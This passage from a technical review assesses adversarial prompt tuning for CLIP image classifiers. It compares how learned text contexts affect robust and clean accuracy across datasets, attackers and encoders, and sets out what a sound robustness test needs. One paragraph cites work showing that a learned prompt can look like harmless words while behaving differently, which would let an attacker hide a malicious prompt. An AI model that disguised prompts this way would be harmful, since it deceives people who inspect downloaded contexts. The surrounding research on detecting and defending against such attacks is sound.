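The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy varies a lot between datasets. On Flowers102, training on attacked images raised robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3. EuroSAT gained 16.8 points of robust accuracy and lost 4.4 of clean accuracy, while Caltech101 gained 7.0 and lost 1.3. Three datasets lost more clean accuracy than they gained in robust accuracy. StanfordCars lost 7.9 points and gained 4.9, FGVCAircraft lost 5.2 and gained 3.9, and Food101 lost 5.7 and gained 4.3. All three require fine distinctions between similar classes. These distinctions may depend on small details that an attacker can easily alter, in which case a context that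 relies less on those details will also make more mistakes on clean images.

### From Flowers102 to ImageNet

Chen and colleagues trained unified contexts on each dataset's base classes, with 16 images per class, and tested them on the same classes. The scores are higher than those above because the model has fewer classes to choose from. The table shows the results for each dataset at a budget of 4/255, starting with the dataset that gained the most robustness.

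| Dataset | Clean, template | Clean, APT | Robust, template | Robust, APT | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 40.65 | 84.90 | 14.81 | 49.57 | 34.8 |
| EuroSAT | 48.19 | 81.76 | 23.48 | 54.81 | 31.3 |
| Caltech101 | 85.41 | 90.77 | 49.45 | 65.07 | 15.6 |
| UCF101 | 42.71 | 63.19 | 9.88 | 23.73 | 13.9 |
| DTD | 32.87 | 53.36 | 16.09 | 25.35 | 9.3 |
| StanfordCars | 12.49 | 40.23 | 2.10 | 10.27 | 8.2 |
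| OxfordPets | 74.11 | 74.22 | 20.15 | 27.38 | 7.2 |
| FGVCAircraft | 10.26 | 21.19 | 0.66 | 7.08 | 6.4 |
| SUN397 | 39.81 | 53.40 | 7.91 | 14.27 | 6.4 |
| Food101 | 59.49 | 37.22 | 4.92 | 10.11 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet | 43.65 | 44.54 | 11.36 | 13.78 | 2.4 |
| Average | 44.51 | 58.62 | 14.62 | 27.40 | 12.8 |

Flowers102 and EuroSAT account for almost half of the average gain in robustness. The median gain is 8.2 points, and without these two datasets the average would be 8.3.

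The template's clean accuracy on Food101 looks like an error. Food101 is the only dataset on which the encoder trained for 4/255 scores higher on clean images than the one trained for 1/255, and it reaches only 23.5% on all 101 classes. So APT probably did not lower clean accuracy on Food101 by 22 points, and its average gain in clean accuracy is probably larger than the table shows.

Learned contexts add little accuracy on ImageNet because TeCoA had already fitted the encoder to the template's text vectors using the entire ImageNet training set. Li and colleagues therefore expect the template to be close to optimal there, and with 16 images per class their unified context added only 1.1 points of clean and 1.9 points of robust accuracy. With less data, a learned context can lower clean accuracy. When Chen and colleagues tested all 1,000 classes, the template's clean accuracy was 40.1%, while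 APT's was 37.9% with one image per class, 39.1% with four and 41.1% with sixteen.

OxfordPets may be a milder case of the same thing. At 1/255, APT raised robust accuracy on its base classes by only 0.9 points, the smallest gain on any dataset. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so TeCoA probably also fitted the encoder to the template for many of the pets.

The best type of context also depends on the dataset. At every amount of training data, class-specific contexts beat the unified context on Flowers102 but lost to it on ImageNet. With 16 images per class and four vectors per context, they were even worse than the template on ImageNet, at 37.2% clean and 9.5% robust accuracy.

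### One vector or sixteen?

Li and colleagues also varied the context length, with 16 images per class and a budget of 4/255. These are the average accuracies (%) over the eleven datasets:

| Vectors | Numbers in a unified context | Unified, clean | Unified, robust | Class-specific, clean | Class-specific, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 43.63 | 16.75 | 53.77 | 20.77 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 48.09 | 18.59 | 54.07 | 20.53 |
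| 8 | 4,096 | 50.19 | 19.65 | 54.21 | 20.52 |
| 16 | 8,192 | 51.06 | 20.19 | 54.21 | 20.68 |

With one vector, the unified context gains almost two thirds of the robustness it gains with sixteen. Doubling the length from eight to sixteen adds only half a point, so contexts much longer than sixteen vectors would probably gain little more.

Length makes almost no difference to the robustness of class-specific contexts. A context with one vector per class has about 102,000 parameters on average over the eleven datasets, twelve times as many as the long unified context, but is only 0.6 points more robust. With 16 images per class, the amount of data seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

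The "prompt word" in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* is a context of one vector. The abstract reports gains over the templates of 13 points in clean accuracy and 8.5 in robust accuracy at 4/255, but doesn't state how many training images were used. These figures can't be the 16-image result above, because one unified vector gained only 10.7 and 6.4 points there. One vector per class gained 20.8 and 10.4 points, more than the abstract reports, and the paper lists a single learned "word" for each dataset. The abstract's figures therefore most likely describe a unified context trained on all the images, which on most datasets means far more than 16 per class.

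### Visual prompts and linear layers

A user can also add a few thousand learned numbers to a frozen model in places other than the text. Li and colleagues compared APT with two alternatives on the same robust encoder. A *visual prompt* is a learned pattern of pixel values that the user adds to every image before classifying it. The other alternative replaces the text encoder with a linear layer trained on the image vectors of attacked images. The table gives average clean and robust accuracy (%).

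| Training images per class | Visual prompt, 1/255 | Linear layer, 1/255 | Visual prompt, 4/255 | Linear layer, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.6 / 31.6 | 30.6 / 21.7 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 |
| 4 | 45.0 / 32.4 | 46.9 / 34.4 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 |
| 16 | 45.7 / 33.6 | 66.4 / 51.0 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 |
| All | 50.6 / 39.0 | 71.1 / 56.9 | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 |

At 4/255, the visual prompt trained on all images was only 2.8 points more robust than the template, while the unified context gained 14.5 points. Li and colleagues gave the visual prompt a size of 52 to match the number of parameters in the unified context. A colour square 52 pixels wide has 8,112 values, which is consistent with that match. But they also describe the prompt as padding, and a frame 52 pixels wide around the image would have about 107,000 values. If they used a frame, the text context did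 better with far fewer parameters.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the visual prompt. Its training loss includes both the clean and the attacked image, but the attack doesn't account for the pattern that the prompt adds. APT lost most of its robustness gain when it trained on attacks that didn't account for the current context. A visual prompt trained on attacks that account for its pattern might do better.

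Adding a visual prompt to a finished APT context raised robust accuracy from 24.8% to 25.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 54.9% to 54.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, though the effect is small.

### Why the linear layer approximates a ceiling

A linear layer can copy the classifier that any set of text vectors forms. It scores class $i$ by $\langle a_i, f(x) \rangle + b_i$, where the weights $a_i$ and the offset $b_i$ are free. If $a_i = \hat{w}_i$ and $b_i = 0$, then

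$$\langle a_i, f(x) \rangle = \|f(x)\|_2 \, \cos(w_i, f(x))$$

The length of the image vector is the same for every class, so the layer ranks the classes as CLIP does, on both clean and attacked images. The most robust linear layer is therefore at least as robust as the most robust context.

Training doesn't necessarily find that layer, so the true ceiling for this encoder is probably somewhat higher than the measured 27.5%. On ImageNet with 100 images per class, the layer did not fit even its training images well, and training for 50 epochs instead of 20 did not help.

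The class-specific contexts came within half a point of the linear layer's robustness at 4/255 and slightly exceeded it at 1/255. The unified context, which has only 8,192 parameters compared with the layer's 512 weights per class, was 2.7 points behind at 4/255. Tuning the text prompt can therefore provide most of the robustness that a linear classifier could get from this encoder. The remaining errors under attack are mostly due to the image encoder, which no prompt can change.

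Li and colleagues say that with 16 or more images per class, APT is about as robust as the linear layer and considerably more accurate on clean images. For ViT-B/32, this is true only of the class-specific contexts, which are up to 4.5 points more accurate on clean images. The unified context is about as accurate as the linear layer on clean images and two to three points less robust.

The text encoder helps much more when training data is scarce. With one image per class at 4/255, the linear layer's robust accuracy was 8.5%, below the template's 10.3%, and its clean accuracy was almost 14 points lower. The layer has to learn what a daisy looks like from one image, whereas a context is paired with the word "daisy" and can draw on what CLIP has already learned about it. Like class-specific contexts, the layer also works only for the classes it was trained on.

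### Larger and differently trained encoders

Learned contexts also work on other robust encoders. With a ResNet-50, 16 images per class and a budget of 1/255, the unified context raised clean accuracy from 37.4% to 58.4% and robust accuracy from 22.4% to 38.3%. The linear layer had slightly higher robust accuracy, at 39.1%, but its clean accuracy was only 50.1%.

Chen and colleagues added a larger model and a FARE encoder in 2026. The table gives average accuracies (%) on the base classes of ten datasets, excluding ImageNet, at 4/255 with 16 images per class. The first row is the average of the individual results listed earlier.

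| Image encoder | Clean, template | Clean, APT | Robust, template | Robust, APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| FARE, ViT-B/32 | 50.7 | 69.3 | 18.8 | 35.5 |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 49.3 | 76.0 | 35.5 | 59.9 |

The gain in robustness grows with the quality of the encoder, from 14 points on the TeCoA ViT-B/32 to 17 on FARE and 24 on the larger ViT-L/14. This fits the idea that a context helps most when the encoder already limits how far an attack can move the image vector. The encoder also matters more than the context, since the ViT-L/14 with the plain template is more robust than the TeCoA ViT-B/32 with a learned context.

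The last two rows may be slightly too low. Chen and colleagues' ten-dataset averages for the TeCoA ViT-B/32 match the individual results only if they divided the totals by eleven instead of ten. If they did the same for the other encoders, the correct figures are 1.1 times those shown.

APT was also trained on OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on a different collection of images and text, and reached 69.8% clean and 35.4% robust accuracy on base classes. A standard encoder should have almost no robustness at this perturbation budget, so either the result comes from an adversarially trained encoder or it contradicts the finding by Li and colleagues that APT fails without one.

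### What do the vectors contain?

The words nearest to the learned vectors are just as unrelated to the datasets when the context has one vector as when it has sixteen. Li and colleagues found "wannabe" for flowers, "fires" for cars, "instyle" for pets, "gettys" for scenes, "thbewithy" for human actions and a pair of brackets for dishes. "Strategic" for aircraft seems to fit better, but with eleven datasets one such match could easily be chance.

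If these words captured what the vectors do, the words themselves should work as a prompt. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by replacing each vector of an APT context with its nearest word. They also proposed a method, PFPT, that looks for useful words directly and adds them to the template. It works in two steps:

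1. **Find candidates.** For each position in the prompt, PFPT uses the gradient of the loss on attacked images to rank the entries in CLIP's vocabulary and keeps the best ones.
2. **Test combinations.** It joins the candidates that have the same rank in every position. It then scores each combination by its accuracy on attacked images and by how closely its predictions on clean images match the template's.

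The table gives average accuracies (%) at 4/255 with 16 images per class. The learned vectors are the unified context from Li and colleagues, who report template scores slightly different from those in the first row.

| Context | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 32.84 | 10.08 |
| Nearest words to APT's vectors | 34.26 | 11.24 |
| Words found by PFPT | 37.59 | 13.77 |
| APT's learned vectors | 51.06 | 20.19 |

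Replacing the vectors with their nearest words removed about nine tenths of the gain. The context's robustness must therefore come mostly from the difference between each vector and its nearest word. Real words can help when a search selects them for robustness, but they gained less than half as much as the vectors. A more thorough search might find better words, since PFPT tests only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

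APT as its inventors use it has a large lead over PFPT on average. Zhou and colleagues conclude that PFPT outperforms "APT", but they use that name for the version with nearest words.

ImageNet is a surprising exception. PFPT reached 44.9% clean and 14.8% robust accuracy there, compared with about 41.0% and 12.2% for APT's learned vectors. Every sequence of words is also a possible sequence of vectors, so APT could in principle do at least as well. If the tests are comparable, APT's training stopped well short of the best context on ImageNet, and the template is further from optimal than Li and colleagues assume.

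There is a more general reason to distrust nearest words. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a learned prompt for a language model can solve one task while its nearest words spell out a text about something else. They trained prompts for GPT-2 on five text classification tasks and added a penalty for moving away from a chosen text:

$$\ell(p) + \gamma \, \frac{\|p - e\|_2^2}{L}$$

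Here $\ell(p)$ is the usual loss of the prompt $p$, $e$ contains the word embeddings of the chosen text, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences. Average accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly. The match was much worse for four-token texts and better for longer prompts and larger models.

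This experiment shows that a vector can stay close to a word without having the effect the word's meaning suggests. It used language models and deliberately steered the prompts, so it does not prove that APT's vectors behave the same way. Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this mismatch to hide a malicious prompt behind harmless words. Someone who downloads a learned context would have to test it on images, because a sensible list of nearest words would be no evidence that it is safe.

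## Do the gains hold against an attacker who knows the learned prompt?

The gains are smaller against an attacker who uses the learned prompt, but they remain if the encoder is robust. On a standard encoder, text-only contexts have shown almost no robustness to this attacker, apart from one unconfirmed result on a larger model.

This mostly resolves a conflict between the two founding papers. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPT raised the average accuracy of a standard ViT-B/16 under attack from 13.6% to 37.0%. Li and colleagues found that on standard encoders APT was no more robust than the template, or collapsed during training, though they give no figures for these runs. Both methods learn the same kind of context but were tested against different attackers. In the APT tests, the attacker knows the finished context and uses it as the attack prompt. In the AdvPT tests, the attacker does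 not know that the defender has tuned a prompt, and the attack behind the 37.0% uses no text.

The papers also use different attack budgets, which makes the discrepancy harder to explain. AdvPT's attacker has a budget of 16/255, at least four times that of APT's attacker, so AdvPT should have scored lower.

### What is ignorance of the prompt worth?

Li and colleagues tested this for APT on the TeCoA encoder, using contexts trained on all the available images. They ran 100-step PGD attacks at 4/255, first with the learned context and then with each prompt from their six-prompt experiment. The table gives average robust accuracy (%).

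| Attack prompt | Unified context | Class-specific context |
|---|---|---|
| The learned context itself | 24.76 | 27.05 |
| Class name only | 35.78 | 42.43 |
| "a photo of a" | 35.30 | 42.09 |
| "an image of a" | 35.37 | 42.10 |
| "this is a photo of a" | 35.26 | 42.04 |
| Random letters | 37.92 | 44.17 |
| Random digits | 36.58 | 43.35 |

Let $R(t, t')$ be the robust accuracy when the model uses prompt $t$ and the attacker uses prompt $t'$. Suppose a researcher tests a learned context $v$ by attacking through the template $t^*$. The measured gain over the template then has two parts:

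$$R(v, t^*) - R(t^*, t^*) = \underbrace{R(v, v) - R(t^*, t^*)}_{\text{gain against an informed attacker}} + \underbrace{R(v, t^*) - R(v, v)}_{\text{value of secrecy}}$$

The templates score 10.34% when the attacker uses them too. If the learned contexts were tested with the wrong attack prompt, the measured gain for the unified context would be 24.96 points. Of these, 14.42 hold against an attacker who knows the context, and 10.54 depend on keeping it secret. For the class-specific context, the measured gain would be 31.75 points, of which 16.71 would hold. The test would therefore overstate the gain by 73% for the unified context and 90% for the class-specific context.

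Among the six untrained prompts, attacking with a different prompt from the one used for classification raised accuracy by little more than three points. Training evidently moves the text vectors much further from those of an ordinary phrase than rewording the phrase does, and class-specific contexts have more freedom to move. But an attack using "a photo of a" still lowers the unified context's accuracy from 55.0% to 35.3%, so much of the damage transfers from one prompt to another.

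Li and colleagues also use this experiment to check for *gradient masking*, where adversarial images still exist but the defence makes the gradient useless for finding them. One warning sign is that attacks computed with another prompt do more damage than those computed with the model's own. Here the model's own prompt gave the strongest attack in all twelve comparisons, by at least ten points.

They also conclude that APT's robustness generalises to attacks from other prompts. This holds for these six prompts, but people wrote four of them and the other two are random strings, so none is a context that an attacker trained.

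### Stronger attacks on the robust encoder

PGD with the right prompt can still miss adversarial images, so Li and colleagues ran three more attacks on the same contexts. TPGD increases the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the clean and the attacked image. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, works on the score gap between the true class and its strongest rival instead of the cross-entropy. The third is AutoAttack. These are average accuracies (%) at 4/255:

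| Attack | Template | Unified context | Class-specific context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.98 | 54.95 | 59.43 |
| TPGD | 23.34 | 39.40 | 42.80 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.34 | 24.76 | 27.05 |
| CW | 10.02 | 22.17 | 24.69 |
| AutoAttack | 8.55 | 19.69 | 22.47 |

Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy is 11.1 points higher with the unified context than with the template, and 13.9 points higher with the class-specific context. These gains are about a quarter and a sixth smaller, respectively, than under PGD. A stronger attack would have to break more than half of the images that either context still classifies correctly to bring it down to the template's 8.55%, and the table contains no evidence that such an attack exists.

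The relative losses are more informative than the percentage-point losses. Going from PGD to AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy by 17% for both the template and the class-specific context, and by 20% for the unified context. If the learned contexts only masked gradients, they would have lost far more than the template. CW does affect them somewhat more, reducing the unified context's robust accuracy by 10% and the template's by 3%. A small part of APT's advantage under PGD may therefore come from training and testing with the same cross-entropy loss.

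The TPGD row shows that an attacker who knows the prompt also needs a good objective. TPGD used the right prompt but a poor objective, and it left the unified context at 39.4% accuracy, higher than PGD did with a better objective and random letters as the attack prompt. The attack in AdvPT's main test is weak in both respects, since it uses no text and increases a KL divergence between image vectors.

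### Retests on standard encoders

*Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained text-only contexts on standard encoders as a baseline for its own method, which also learns vectors for the image side. Training used 16 context vectors, 16 images per class and two-step PGD at 1/255. Zhou and colleagues, who developed FAP, did much the same with a standard ViT-B/32, and their test procedure explicitly computes the attack through the learned prompt. The scores below are averages over the eleven datasets.

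| Retest | Standard encoder | Attack | Budget | Attack prompt | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | PGD, 100 steps | 1/255 | learned context | 3.86% |
| Luo and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack | 1/255 | learned context | near zero on many datasets |
| Luo and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | TI-FGSM, a transfer attack | 1/255 | not stated | 31.60% |
| Luo and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | PGD, 100 steps | 1/255 | learned context | 38.03% |
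| Zhou and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | PGD, 100 steps | 1/255 | learned context | no improvement with more training images |

Luo and colleagues describe their PGD test as white-box, so the table lists the learned context as the attack prompt. The same ViT-B/16 context had 74.4% clean accuracy and 31.6% accuracy under a transfer attack, which requires no access to the target model. Accuracy fell to 3.9% under the white-box attack, even with the smallest perturbation budget in use.

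This retest has no template score, so it does not directly give the gain from training. Zhou and colleagues report a template score for ViT-B/32 under the same attack and budget. The two models differ in patch size, but Zhou and colleagues found FAP no more robust on ViT-B/16 than on ViT-B/32, so a rough comparison is possible. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under 100-step PGD at 1/255.

| Dataset | Template, ViT-B/32 | Learned context, ViT-B/16 | Learned context, ViT-L/14 |
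|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.6 | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| Caltech101 | 26.2 | 23.8 | 75.8 |
| DTD | 5.1 | 6.4 | 44.0 |
| EuroSAT | 0.0 | 0.2 | 29.6 |
| OxfordPets | 3.3 | 2.7 | 38.1 |
| FGVCAircraft | 0.0 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Food101 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 29.3 |
| Flowers102 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 63.5 |
| StanfordCars | 0.3 | 0.6 | 38.0 |
| SUN397 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 37.1 |
| UCF101 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 39.5 |
| Average | 4.3 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

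The first two columns are nearly the same. Most of the robustness in both comes from Caltech101, an easy dataset, and without it the learned context averages 1.9%. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that APT does not beat the template on a standard encoder. Jia and colleagues also found 3.8% when they retested APT on ViT-B/32, though other figures in that retest look unreliable.

Luo and colleagues also saw minimal improvement when they raised the number of training images per class from 4 to 64. On the TeCoA encoder, by contrast, the robust accuracy of a unified context more than doubled between one image per class and the full training sets. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, going from one image per class to sixteen raised clean accuracy from 52.0% to 60.7%, still slightly below the template's 61.9%. On ImageNet the context ended up almost ten points below the template. Training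 on attacks had lowered the model's clean accuracy without visibly improving its robustness.

The ViT-L/14 column doesn't fit this pattern. Luo and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more robust encoder, and at a budget of 1/255 some of the difference may be real. But Schlarmann and colleagues measured 0.0% for a standard ViT-L/14 at 2/255, so robustness would have to fall from 38% to zero when the budget increases by 1/255. The test attack may also have been too weak. Its step size equals the whole budget, so PGD can make large moves but not small corrections, and cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a model is very confident. Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on ViT-B/16. Until someone runs it on ViT-L/14, with the template for comparison, the 38% is weak evidence that a text context can protect a standard encoder.

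No retest measures AdvPT's own training procedure separately. Luo and colleagues write that AdvPT fails against attacks newly computed against the defended model, but they use a single text-only baseline to represent both APT and AdvPT. They don't report a separate score for a context trained on stored image vectors.

### Why does text need a robust encoder?

The context probably doesn't fail on standard encoders mainly because it has too few learned parameters compared with the encoders, although Li and colleagues suggest this explanation. They report that the linear layer also failed on standard encoders, and for ImageNet such a layer has 512,000 weights. A linear layer can copy any classifier that a text prompt produces, so if training it on attacked images does not help, a longer or class-specific context is unlikely to help either.

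Image-side prompts were more robust with fewer learned parameters. Luo and colleagues inserted 16 learned vectors at each of the 12 layers of the standard ViT-B/16 image encoder, about 147,000 parameters in all. With the same images, budget and attack, average robust accuracy was 39.7%, about ten times that of the text-only context, and clean accuracy was almost the same at 73.6%. These vectors change how the encoder responds to each pixel, which text prompts cannot do. Changing the training loss for the text-only context made little difference. When they trained it to imitate a second CLIP model that saw clean images, robust accuracy rose from 3.86% to 4.11%.

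Some image prompts work less well. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that added a learned pixel pattern to the input of a standard ResNet-18. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 16.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 27.7%.

The collapses in training have a plausible explanation in the loss function. Suppose the attacker can always push one wrong class's cosine 0.05 above that of the true class. With CLIP's temperature of about 0.01, the cross-entropy is then at least

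$$\log(1 + e^{0.05/0.01}) \approx 5.0$$

A context that gave every class the same text vector would make all the gaps zero, whatever the attacker did to the image. Its loss would be $\log K$, which is 3.9 for the 47 classes of DTD and 4.6 for the 101 classes of Food101. Gradient descent can therefore reduce a loss above this value by making the classes indistinguishable. On a robust encoder, training can instead move in useful directions that have an even lower loss.

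Li and colleagues do not describe their collapsed models, but Zhou and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a method that learns separate image and text prompts from attacked images. With one training image per class on Food101, the method's clean accuracy was 1.07%, close to the 0.99% expected from random guessing. Their text-only contexts did not collapse this way on Food101.

### Which prompt did AdvPT's AutoAttack use?

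AutoAttack needs a text prompt to attack CLIP, but Zhang and colleagues do not say which prompt they used to get AdvPT's average of 17.3%. Their threat model suggests it was the hand-written template.

The retest by Luo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their text-only context, with the same ViT-B/16 encoder, averaged 2.2% under PGD at 1/255 on the eight datasets that AdvPT uses. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can make every change available at 1/255 and many more, so 17.3% would be remarkably high against an attacker who knew the prompt. It would mean that training on stored vectors produces a far more robust context than training on fresh attacks, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found when they compared fixed and current attack prompts on a robust encoder.

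This evidence is circumstantial because the two contexts come from different training procedures. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so rerunning AutoAttack through the learned context could settle the question. For now, AdvPT's results are best read as measuring robustness to an attacker who does not know the prompt.

### Can the prompt stay secret?

The weaker threat model is reasonable in some settings. A company can build a classifier on a public CLIP encoder, keep its 32-kilobyte learned context on its own server and return only the answers. An attacker can download the encoder and compute gradients through it but does not have the text vectors. In that case, for APT on the TeCoA encoder, the 35.3% measured with "a photo of a" would be a better estimate of robustness than 24.8%.

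But the attacker can train a context too. The class names are often public or easy to guess, and so is the training method. Chen and colleagues trained APT in about 13 minutes on DTD and under six hours on ImageNet, using a single graphics card. A context trained on similar images for the same classes and encoder would probably give directions closer to the defender's than an English phrase does, and an attack computed through it would then do more damage.

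It is unknown how much more accuracy APT's unified context would lose to an attacker who knows it. The attacker could always fall back on the template, so robust accuracy should lie between 24.8% and 35.3%. Li and colleagues mention that an attacker might tune a context, but they treat this as an attack on the model's text input, which their threat model excludes. They expect APT to withstand such an attack but did not test it. But an attacker who only uses a trained context to compute changes to the image is well within their threat model.

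Keeping the prompt secret also doesn't protect against attacks that don't use it. The Square Attack in AutoAttack uses only the model's outputs, so it can be run against a service that returns class scores and allows thousands of queries. The embedding-space attack in the AdvPT paper uses only the image encoder.

If a secret context leaks, replacing it might restore only part of the lost protection. Training again on the same classes may produce much the same text vectors, whereas a new cryptographic key is random and unrelated to the old one. Researchers could test this by training several contexts on different samples of images and attacking each one with adversarial images made using the others, which would add a few columns to the transfer test by Li and colleagues.

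### What a sound test needs

The main result should assume that the attacker knows everything, including the learned context. Results for a secret prompt are also useful, but they should be reported separately and clearly labeled. The difference between the two is how much protection a user would lose if the prompt leaked.

For a fair comparison with the template, each prompt should also be tested against an attack computed through that prompt, with the same encoder and attack budget. A context trained on clean images should be tested the same way, because otherwise better knowledge of the dataset can be mistaken for robustness. Li and colleagues come closest to this standard. Luo and colleagues leave out the template, and Zhang and colleagues don't test an attacker who knows the prompt.

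Several further checks would catch the problems described above:

- **Run AutoAttack on the model that gets the score.** Otherwise some images can count as robust although nothing has attacked them, as may have happened with AdvPT.
- **Combine attacks image by image.** An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack and every attack prompt. Taking the lowest average can miss images that only a weaker attack breaks.
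- **Increase the budget until the model fails.** Robust accuracy should never rise with the budget. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so a model that still does better than a constant guess has exposed a faulty attack.
- **Check that the attack has converged.** If doubling the number of steps lowers the score noticeably, the original attack was too short.

Whether an attack has converged matters most when the defence is complicated. *TAPT* describes a method that adapts the prompts to each test image, and its tests include an attacker who optimises against both CLIP's loss and part of the loss that drives the adaptation. Average robust accuracy over eleven datasets was 46.3% under this attack, compared with 50.1% against an attacker who knows about the defence but only varies the images to make the attack transfer better. The stronger attack also took much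 longer to converge, so stopping it early would have made the defence look better than it is. A fixed text context is easier to test because its class vectors are constant once training ends, so an informed attacker needs only the ordinary gradient through the image encoder.

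## Do learned contexts carry over to new classes and datasets?

A unified context trained on ImageNet is slightly more robust than the template on new pictures of the same classes and, on average, on other datasets. When trained on only some of a dataset's classes, it usually does worse than the template on the rest, even on unmodified images. Large gains such as those on Flowers102 and EuroSAT therefore apply only to the classes in the training data.

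Three tests measure how well a context carries over:

| Test | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | ImageNet | other kinds of pictures of ImageNet classes |
| Cross-dataset | ImageNet | the ten other datasets |
| Base-to-new | half of a dataset's classes | the other half |

For APT, the encoder is the TeCoA ViT-B/32 and the attack is 100-step PGD at 4/255, unless stated otherwise.

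### New pictures of the same classes

Li and colleagues trained contexts of four vectors on 16 ImageNet images per class and tested them on four datasets with the same classes. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs collected the same way as the original. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The table gives robust accuracy (%) and includes the linear layer trained on attacked images for comparison.

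| Dataset | Template | Unified context | Class-specific context | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10.28 | 12.33 | 9.49 | 12.90 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 7.49 | 9.04 | 6.65 | 9.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 7.21 | 8.04 | 4.83 | 5.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.80 | 6.97 | 3.57 | 4.55 |
| ObjectNet | 1.15 | 1.49 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The unified context beats the template by 0.3 to 1.6 points in accuracy under attack on the four shifted datasets, and its clean accuracy is also slightly higher on all of them. These gains are small, but the gain on ImageNet itself was only two points, and most of the relative advantage carries over. The unified context classifies about 20% more attacked images correctly than the template on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, 30% more on ObjectNet, and 12% more on ImageNet-Sketch.

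Class-specific contexts score below the template on every dataset, including ImageNet, where 16 images per class are too few for them. They also lose more robust accuracy than the template when the image style changes. On ImageNet-Sketch, the template keeps 70% of its robust accuracy on ImageNet, the unified context 65%, the class-specific context 51% and the linear layer 39%. On ImageNet-V2, all four classifiers keep between 70% and 74%.

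The number of parameters per class probably explains this order. The linear layer has 512 weights for each class and the class-specific context has 2,048 numbers, enough to fit details that appear in the class's 16 training photographs but not in drawings. The unified context shares the same 2,048 numbers across all 1,000 classes, so information about what each class looks like has to come from its name.

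Chen and colleagues repeated the test with unified contexts of 16 vectors, replacing ObjectNet with ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. APT's robust accuracy was 1.6 points above the template's on ImageNet-V2, 0.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.8 on ImageNet-R and 0.1 on ImageNet-A. The first three gains are close to those of Li and colleagues, but the ImageNet-R scores differ. The template's robust accuracy there is 12.5% in Chen and colleagues' paper and 5.8% in Li and colleagues'. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Chen and colleagues probably had the model choose among those 200 and Li and colleagues among all 1,000.

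### AdvPT on the ImageNet variants

Zhang and colleagues also trained AdvPT on ImageNet and tested it on four of these variants. They used standard encoders and an embedding-space PGD attack at 16/255, which uses no text. The table gives robust accuracy (%).

| Dataset | ViT-B/16, template | ViT-B/16, AdvPT | ViT-L/14, template | ViT-L/14, AdvPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.6 | 19.9 | 28.5 | 42.9 |
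| ImageNet-V2 | 6.2 | 16.3 | 25.6 | 38.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.3 | 22.0 | 34.3 | 43.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 4.7 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 20.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.9 | 9.4 | 20.7 | 25.8 |

AdvPT gained 3.4 to 12.9 points on the variants, far more than APT, but it was tested against a much weaker attacker. These results show that the learned context still helps on changed images when the distortions aren't designed to defeat it, but not that it would withstand an attacker who knows the context.

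As with APT, the smaller encoder gained much more on ImageNet-V2 (10.1 points, three quarters of its gain on ImageNet) than on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch (3.5 points, about a quarter). Its clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2 and 3.1 on ImageNet-R, but fell by more than a point on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. With ViT-L/14, clean accuracy rose slightly on all four datasets.

Zhang and colleagues did not test AdvPT on classes outside its training data, so the evidence on new classes comes from APT.

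### From ImageNet to ten other datasets

The cross-dataset test combines the learned context vectors, unchanged, with the class names of a dataset not used to train them. Li and colleagues report an average of 32.5% clean and 12.1% robust accuracy over the ten datasets, compared with 31.4% and 10.4% for the TeCoA encoder alone. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test, APT raised robust accuracy by less, from 10.85% with the template to 11.70%, and lowered clean accuracy from 33.03% to 31.45%.

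The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images per class | 100 | 16 |
| Context length | 1 | 16 |
| Learned numbers | 512 | 8,192 |
| Prompts in the main comparison | apparently "a photo of a [CLASS]" everywhere | a separate template for each dataset |

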